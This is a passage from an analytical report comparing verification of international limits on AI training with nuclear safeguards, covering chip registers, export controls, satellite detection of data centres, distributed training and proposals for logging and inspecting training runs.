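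The ratings are judgements, but the contrast between compute and the rest is hard to dispute. It is also why compute is compared to uranium, because regulators can still watch the physical input if designs and expertise leak.

In one respect, AI chips are easier to count than fissile material. Uranium and plutonium pass through processing plants as gas, liquid or powder, so operators have to measure the amount. A cheater can try to hide small diversions within the measurement error. Chips are separate objects that a factory can number.

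A threshold quantity is harder to set for chips than for fissile material. A bomb takes roughly eight kilograms of plutonium however long its builder works, but a developer with half as many chips can train the same model by running them for twice as long. If training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and each H100 delivers 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the developer needs about 12,000 chips for 90 days or 6,000 for 180 days. A "significant quantity" of chips would also have to be lowered as algorithms improve, as would a compute threshold.

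The supply chain has become slightly more concentrated since 2024. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC and Samsung's combined share of the foundry market at 74.3 percent; by mid-2026 it was 78.4 percent. But suppliers can exclude a buyer only as long as their governments want them to, and government policy has been much less steady. Sastry and colleagues cited a US order of October 2023 that required companies to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later, the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a newer chip than the H100, to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

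### Why chips are harder to follow

Few people have a lawful reason to own a kilogram of plutonium. But Nvidia and its competitors sell AI chips by the million to cloud companies, banks, universities and drug makers, so a crate of chips is not in itself suspicious to an official who finds it.

Chips also lack the physical traces that help nuclear inspectors. Centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Chips give off no radiation, and outside a data centre they look much like other electronics.

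This makes chips easier to smuggle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists smuggling among the weak points of any verification system based on compute. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them.

Sastry and colleagues describe one response, an international chip register. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identifier that is hard to fake, and every seller and reseller would report transfers to a central ledger. Auditors could then visit a data centre and check that the chips registered there were present. It is not yet clear how to add such an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. But a cheater would struggle to build a secret factory for unregistered chips, and auditors could look for undeclared output at known factories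 by monitoring equipment or purchases of materials.

The obvious flaw in a register of AI chips is that companies have already sold millions of them unregistered. A similar gap in plutonium records would be effectively permanent, because plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb makers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Material that a state hid in 1970 is still usable. AI chips go out of date within years, as newer ones do far more work for the same electricity, so the gap in a chip register would shrink as owners replaced their old chips.

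For example, suppose that owners retire chips after five years, that the computing power sold doubles each year, and that manufacturers register every new chip once the register opens. If sales in the final year before the register opens are 100 units of computing power, sales in the four years before that were 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 units. About 194 units are therefore unregistered when the register opens.

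| Years after the register opens | Unregistered | Registered | Unregistered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 188 | 200 | 48% |
| 2 | 175 | 600 | 23% |
| 3 | 150 | 1,400 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 0 | 6,200 | 0% |

Most of the early improvement comes from growing sales rather than from retiring old chips. If sales stayed level, 40 percent of the stock would still be unregistered after three years.

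The percentages make the register look more effective than it would be. After three years, the unregistered chips still have 150 units of computing power, about three-quarters of what they had at the start. A state that had secretly gathered many of them could still train whatever they could train before, and more as algorithms improved. It could also keep them running past the fifth year if it was willing to pay for the electricity. A register started today would therefore do little against a cheater this year but much more in three or four years. Each year of delay adds more chips to the unregistered stock than any year before it.

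### Rented chips and the US rule of November 2026

A company can train an AI model remotely on chips in another country, whereas a state needs plutonium in its possession to build a bomb with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, had remote access to around 2,300 leading chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

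A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that the data centre's owner bought for another purpose and later rents to such customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

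"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. INF Tech was using three times the limit even if its chips were no better than H100s. A customer with 760 H100s would need almost four years to complete the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example.

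The limit is therefore low enough to rule out a large training run at one site. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that operate together, so a developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected operators. Enforcement also depends on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers and whether those customers are honest about who owns them.

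A restraint agreement would face the same problem as this national trade rule. If its parties counted only the chips on each other's territory, they would miss the chips each side rented abroad. They would have to record who uses the chips as well as where they are, which means asking cloud companies for a kind of customer information that nuclear inspectors have never needed.

### The risk of a second supply chain

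Critics of export controls argue that the controls destroy the bottleneck they rely on. A state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and its chip companies gain a home market without foreign competitors. Once it has a complete supply chain of its own, its rivals can no longer cut it off or use their sales records to learn how much compute it has. Britain is a nuclear precedent. After the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with it in 1946, Britain built its own reactors and tested a bomb in 1952.

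SMIC's growth is weak evidence for this account. Foundry revenue was at a record worldwide, so SMIC would probably have grown anyway, and Beijing was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022. CXMT lost market share in the latest quarter. Export controls have more plausibly sped up a Chinese effort than created one. Defenders of the controls think the time gained is worth it. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, calls limits on compute critical to preserving US advantages over adversaries. But even if the controls keep the US ahead, the bottleneck may be gone by the time somebody wants to use it for an agreement.

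A second chip supply chain, in China, would defeat an effort to deny China chips, but it need not prevent inspectors from counting chips under an agreement that China has joined. Counting requires only that the factories be few and known, and some of them can be Chinese. The United States and the Soviet Union each produced their own plutonium and still signed treaties limiting their arsenals. China might even be readier to sign if it made its own chips, since it would have less reason to fear that rivals would cut off supplies once it had revealed what it owned. But inspectors would then have to enter SMIC's plants as well as TSMC's, and both companies guard their manufacturing methods closely.

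## Visible and hidden facilities

Inspectors can carefully count the plutonium or chips at a state's declared sites and still learn little about its secret ones. A state that wants to cheat can follow the rules at its declared facilities and build a secret one elsewhere. In the repeated game, the time rivals need to find that site is a large part of L, the number of periods for which cheating goes undetected.

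### The record on secret nuclear sites

The IAEA has been much better at monitoring declared facilities than at finding undeclared ones. Baker, whose review runs to early 2023, knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons by building secret facilities while under the same safeguards, and the agency failed to detect them. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

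Governments did not design the original safeguards to find secret plants. According to the experts Baker cites, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to do that, and doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle on their own. Iraq's program exposed this gap, since by the early 1990s the country had come close to building a bomb by using secret facilities while under IAEA inspection.

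In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must report far more, including its uranium mines and any workshops that make centrifuges, and must admit inspectors to these places at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, inspectors can also take samples anywhere in the country. By 2023, more than half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons had adopted the protocol, but many had not, and the treaty is not generally thought to require them to.

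Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but that is limited evidence because hardly any state has tested it. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and one case is not enough to estimate a detection rate. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, but the country's limited cooperation kept them from learning exactly what had happened. Any programme that stayed secret would also be missing from the record, though Baker doubts that there are many, since a state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know. The system can also be slow. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states under the protocol.

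### How investigators find secret nuclear work

Inspectors found the particles in Iran by wiping surfaces, a method called environmental sampling. This method can detect nuclear work even after it has stopped, because traces can remain. Inspectors have no similar test for detecting an AI training run after it has finished.

Inspectors first need to know where to take samples. The IAEA gets most of its leads from national intelligence agencies, which use spies, satellite images and records of nuclear trade. Baker considers these voluntary tips irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites. The IAEA checks the tips on the ground, which gives the findings a credibility abroad that one country's spies could not provide.

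Most of this would carry over to AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting and paying insiders who report secret data centres, and searching customs and bank records for unusual purchases of chips. A large data centre needs many builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. But AI has no inspectorate with the right to follow up a tip.

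The sensor network for nuclear tests has no AI counterpart. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing the waves that reach different stations, much as seismologists locate an earthquake, and trace airborne particles to their source by running wind models backwards. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Verification cost only about $100 million in 2020 and did not require sending anyone into a suspect country. A training run sends no comparable signal across a border. It produces a file on a disk, and outsiders may never learn that the model exists unless the developer releases or uses it.

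Remote sensing also influenced what the nuclear powers were willing to ban. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, the one category that would have required intrusive inspection. Rivals negotiating over AI might likewise start with what they can observe from outside, which is currently very large data centres.

### What surveys of data centres have found

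Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, has catalogued 96 AI data centres worldwide, most of them in the United States. Their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power, with 1.037 gigawatts of computing equipment.

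Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers find AI data centres. They start with news reports, company announcements and local permits, and then examine satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can shed, which indicates how much power its computers use. They reckon that about 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

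The catalogue covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. Earlier that year, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimated that 15 percent of leading AI chips were in sites Epoch AI had identified. Private researchers, working largely from public sources, have therefore found a great deal quickly. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and many smaller ones never make the news.

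These results depend partly on public records in the US. US developers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the generators' number and size. Many other countries publish much less. Even so, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment.

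Images can also expose false or incomplete statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

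According to the same study, satellites are well suited to following construction at a known site, but analysts may not be able to pick out even a very large data centre without knowing roughly where to look. Visible-light images also show little of what happens once a building is finished. Infrared images may help, since working chips give off heat that Wasil and colleagues consider difficult to mask. A commercial infrared satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, though the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing such images on data centres to future research.

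Construction gives rivals time to react. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but a rival that spotted a site halfway through would still have months to object before training began. In the repeated game, L would then be zero, because the cheater would be caught before it gained anything.

### Comparing the electricity

A frontier data centre uses far more electricity than a small uranium enrichment plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW before cooling, based on the specifications of Nvidia's servers. The Memphis site has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW for the whole site, which implies about 150 MW for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's formulas, which estimate peak capacity, give roughly 180 to 210 MW for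 the same number.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. By textbook figures, one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, and modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. A plant that made this amount every year would use 250,000 kilowatt-hours annually, or about 30 kilowatts on average. Older centrifuges and the rest of the plant would add to this, but even ten times as much would be 300 kilowatts, one five-hundredth of what the data centre needs.

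AI is much easier to find by its power use, but investigators looking for centrifuges can also rely on particles and on records of specialised purchases. The comparison also depends on the choice of 100,000 chips. One weapon's worth of uranium a year is a serious danger in a state that has no bomb, but nobody knows how small a dangerous AI cluster could be.

The required size depends on where an agreement sets its compute threshold. The table uses the earlier training example's assumptions that each H100 delivers 40 percent of its peak speed and requires 1.5 kilowatts.

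| Operations in the training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 480 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Four of the sets would forbid training above a specific limit, which two put at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. A cheater would need a site about half the size of the world's largest to break the highest limit in 90 days, but could break the lowest in that time with no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings use.

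More efficient chips also make data centres harder to see, because they use less power for the same computing work. Epoch AI measures each site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's two Memphis sites, uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, well below what H100s themselves need. The equipment at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kilowatts. A developer limited to Huawei's chips therefore needs about two and a half times as much power for the same work, so export controls may have the side effect of making Chinese data centres easier to see.

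### Where detection starts to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Data centres above that size usually need cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Their estimate rests on a single test, in which an automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish their results.

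The estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, a leading xAI model released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster at the top of that range, with 100,000 H100s, could do that much work in about five months.

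Sales records provide a separate check. Chips equivalent to about 20.2 million H100s had been sold worldwide, and Epoch AI had traced the equivalent of 15.7 million to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is far too many to rule out a secret cluster, and a register of new chips would reduce the number only gradually.

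They conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however small the forbidden training run is, but a lower threshold means a violator can use a smaller hidden site, which is harder to find. AI is therefore likely to become harder to detect as algorithms improve. An agreement that began with a high threshold could rely on satellites for some years, but might then need intrusive inspections or more informants to keep working.

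### Training spread over many sites

A developer can train a model across several sites. Each site processes part of the data and works out how the weights should change, and the sites then combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two versions of this, with very different consequences for detection. Large companies can link their own data centres, and communities can pool computers over the ordinary internet.

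Companies have made the most progress in decentralizing training. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. It found that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres and slow the training by at most 5 percent.

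Each of those 23 sites would still draw hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could find them as easily as any other large data centre. But if an agreement capped the size of a single site, every site could be under the cap while the linked group was far above it. Inspectors would have to know which sites were working together, and pictures of the buildings can't show that.

Training over the internet would be harder to detect, because the computers could be small and scattered. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reported that, as of December 2025, the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest models. Home connections are so slow that a straightforward attempt to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, would take about 5,000 years. Researchers have reduced the problem by having the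 computers exchange smaller and less frequent updates, though this somewhat lowers the model's quality.

But the gap with frontier training is closing. The computation used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this unlikely before 2030 because the projects would struggle to assemble enough computers, even though the technical obstacles look manageable. It estimates that they could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on comparisons with the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network. That range is too wide to show whether they could catch up, and the figures are a year old.

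Much of the work in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, is attempting tasks, and separate computers can do this with little communication between them. One project used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model. The more of a model's ability comes from this stage, the less its developer needs one enormous building.

Most of these projects recruit participants openly, so they do not show that a state could train a model in secret. To do that, a state would have to obtain thousands of chips without leaving records and keep everyone involved quiet. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a combination of inspections and other methods would very probably expose such an operation. MIRI is defending an agreement it proposed, and nobody has tried its methods against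 a real evader. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is less confident and lists the growing success of decentralised training among the challenges in searching for hidden clusters.

### What finding a site proves

Discovering an undeclared nuclear plant comes close to proving a violation because, as Baker notes, states generally have no peaceful reason to keep one secret. Discovering a data centre proves very little, since the chips inside could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Epoch AI sometimes cannot even tell which company is using a site, because developers often rent capacity under confidential contracts.

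An agreement could make such a discovery more meaningful by requiring states to declare every data centre above a certain size, so that keeping one secret would itself be a violation. The list would be long. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Almost all of them would be ordinary businesses, and inspectors would still have to check whether any were training a forbidden model.

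## Checking what a known facility is doing

For decades, IAEA inspectors have checked what happens inside known nuclear sites by comparing each operator's records with the material itself. Methods for checking data centres are only proposals, a few of them partly tested, and researchers disagree about whether rival states could ever accept them.

### How inspectors check a declared nuclear site

A state first declares the facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and gives the IAEA their floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the buildings during construction and afterwards. They mostly look and measure, but sometimes bring equipment that can detect an altered room or a new one underground.

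The operator then keeps accounts, usually for several separate areas of the site. For each area, inspectors work out a material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 509 kg, 1 kg is missing. Small gaps are normal, because instruments are inexact and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

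They also have to confirm that the stock is really there. A cheater could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Baker describes how inspectors guard against both, by making quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random sample. If a share q of the containers is short, the sample needed for a probability p of finding at least one is

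n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose an operator removes 100 grams of plutonium from each of 80 containers in a store of 1,000, which adds up to one significant quantity. If inspectors measure 28 containers precisely, they have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with plutonium missing. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from recounting everything. If a seal is intact and the camera has not recorded anyone opening the store, the last count still holds. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and also visit at random times. When the figures don't match, they ask for an explanation and may recount while the operator halts production. The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council simply because it cannot confirm that the state is complying, though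 in practice it has mostly done so when the evidence of a serious violation was fairly clear.

States accept all this largely because it exposes little beyond their nuclear programmes, and precautions limit the exposure further. Officials of the inspected state escort the inspectors and may check their equipment, and the IAEA's cameras do not transmit live pictures abroad. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered to open their own commercial plants to the IAEA. The IAEA's own history, published in 1998, found no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information since 1970.

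### Why AI looks worse, and the reply

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspections would therefore have to be very intrusive, giving inspectors access to a system's inner workings. States would tolerate hardly any such inspections, because armed forces and companies will use AI in so many products that even a limited look at one algorithm could reveal something about others.

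Like Klyman and Piliero, they suggest that states agree on norms of behaviour instead. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Their verdict on AI is a prediction, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. It also concerns military applications, whereas people who want to limit frontier AI mostly propose monitoring chips and large training runs. A cap on training applies equally to an army and a software company, so inspectors need not tell military models from civilian ones. They need to check how much computing a developer did against what it declared, which they might be able to do without reading the algorithm.

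This reply avoids only part of the problem. Inspectors would still have to tell a training run from other work on the same chips. And an agreement on large runs would not cover small military systems that take little computing power to train, such as the image recognition in a drone.

### Checking training records against chip logs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how such monitoring might work. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.) A large model is too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause the work, copy that piece and compute a hash from it. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same data but can't be used to reconstruct the data. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would keep the hash. The timing has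 to be random because a developer who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

The developer would also save a transcript of every training run, including the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would receive only hashes of the transcript. The hashes would reveal nothing about the model, but the developer could not alter the transcript later without being detected.

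Inspectors would then choose chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a few short segments. They would start each segment from one set of saved weights and check that training leads to nearly the same weights as the next saved set. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the transcript passed the check and whether the run was within the rules, but would not see the data or the weights.

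The formula used for the plutonium containers also gives the number of chips to inspect, where q is now the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a fingerprint from a forbidden run. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

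Chip sales have since reached about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. With that stock and Shavit's other assumptions, the formula gives the following.

| Compute threshold (operations) | Chips to check per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,540,000 | 1,540 |
| 10²⁵ | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,400 | 15 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,530 | 2 |

The odds apply only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because fingerprints from the permitted part of a run don't prove a violation. The workload also grows in proportion to the world's stock of computing power, so if that stock doubled every year, the number of inspectors would have to double every year too. Even so, staffing looks manageable at all but the lowest threshold.

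Faked transcripts are a harder problem. Shavit's scheme needs a test that a developer cannot fool even if it spends more on the fake than it spent on the real run. No such test existed when he wrote, and researchers had already found ways around an earlier, easier version. A developer might, for example, present one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that they can check. They could also make the developer commit to its data before it knows which weights the chip will record. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where this doesn't work because the data do not exist in advance.

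The system also works only if chips can log their work and owners let them. Many existing chips lack the security features this requires. Owners also use AI chips for jobs such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to detect which job it was running. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging, and a cheater could do unlogged work on those chips.

### Six layers of verification

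*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and four colleagues, divides the task into four checks. Inspectors must establish that the developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no large data centre is hidden. A sensible cheater would target the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

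The paper then describes six ways, or "layers", to carry out the checks. They are meant to be largely independent, so one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Hackers often defeat such features; owners may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
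| Physical sensors | Meters compare the chips' power use with the declared work | Small violations could hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violators | Other countries may not believe the results |

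A chip's own security features would give the clearest view of what the chip did, but their record is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high official certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and software. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

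Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them for security rather than speed and attach some of them to existing chips. But a meter or network tap could itself be used to spy. Both sides would have to agree on a simple, published design, take samples apart and control what information leaves the building.

Baker and his colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they are also the hardest to confine to a single question, because an engineer who reports an illegal run, or a spy who finds one, probably knows a lot more about the company.

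### What works in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the methods by readiness. Physical inspection and power monitoring are usable now. A register of chips is nearly ready, and so is the commercial form of remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement of the software it is running. Three methods that are very important for a treaty still need research: meters inside the chip that count its operations, proof that a training run happened as declared, and attestation that can withstand a hostile government.

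Power monitoring is usable but not yet reliable for verification. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations. Finer readings could help, since different kinds of computing draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into a real Nvidia H200. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also studies how physical signals from hardware can be used to identify what it is doing. Monitoring thousands of chips whose owner is trying to disguise the work would be much harder than reading one chip in a laboratory.

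Confidential computing, which lets one party run a test on another's data without seeing the data, has also been piloted. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run AI safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. All three wanted the pilot to succeed, so it showed that the procedure can work but not that it would resist an attack by a participant.

Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record everything passing between a cluster and the outside world. Watching that one link is simpler than attaching a device to every chip. Inspectors would still need a way to use the records to check that the declared work was genuine and legal.

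Cryptography offers the most attractive solution in principle. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed under a threshold and keep the rest secret. In 2023, Shavit judged cryptographic methods far too slow for the largest training runs, and proof of training was still an unsolved problem in 2026.

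### The case that preparation would be enough

Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large training runs would be no harder than nuclear verification has been. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, as the superpowers did with their nuclear bases. They would also have to let inspectors near valuable secrets, as they already do when they allow inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges.

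The system also would not have to be complete at the start. Early IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, then expanded to all declared facilities and, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, to undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Baker would therefore begin with a limited AI system that states could strengthen when they had the political will.

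Baker also estimates how much production would be lost to inspections. Nuclear power sales are about 0.4 percent of gross world product, so if plants lose two days a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002 percent of gross world product. For AI, he assumes that a serious violation needs 10,000 chips for a year, which means inspectors would have to examine about 0.023 percent of all AI chips annually. If each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produced all of gross world product, the loss would be about 0.006 percent. He calls these figures extremely rough.

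The estimate is too high for now because it treats AI chips as the whole economy. But it is too low for a strict agreement because it assumes a large violation. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. For a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need to examine about 13 times as many chips, which would raise the loss to around 0.08 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of adding verification features to chips and running the checks.

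Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent an agreement. Baker's argument is weakest on the preparation it calls for. He is optimistic only if inspectors have methods that protect secrets, and the sceptics doubt that anyone can build them.

### Better monitoring, better spying

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology could even make agreement harder. He imagines a modest US–Chinese deal in which neither side has to stop training, but each must declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. Even under this deal, a monitor who checks chip numbers, network traffic and power use could learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

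A series of simple compliance reports could also reveal secrets. Their timing might show how often a laboratory starts a major experiment. A rival that combined them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records might learn when the laboratory will finish its next model. Because the rival can store all this data, a state has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from records that look harmless today.

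Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the deal in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, and those demands increase the first state's fear of spying.

His example is the attempt in early 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government could live with and how much spying the visits might allow. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They never resolved these disputes, and the treaty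 they signed that year left underground tests legal.

Opponents of a complete test ban used technical doubts to argue against it. A tester can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice, so opponents assumed the most favourable conditions for a cheater and supporters stressed the difficulties. Anyone who wants to block an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and Daley expects the same dispute over hidden or divided training runs.

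The loop is a plausible but untested prediction, since no state has yet inspected another's AI data centres. Nuclear history shows that it can be broken. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first missile treaties because it feared espionage, but accepted them in 1987. Better seismic monitoring also reduced the need to enter sensitive sites, though AI inspectors have no equivalent.

### When training compute is the wrong thing to count

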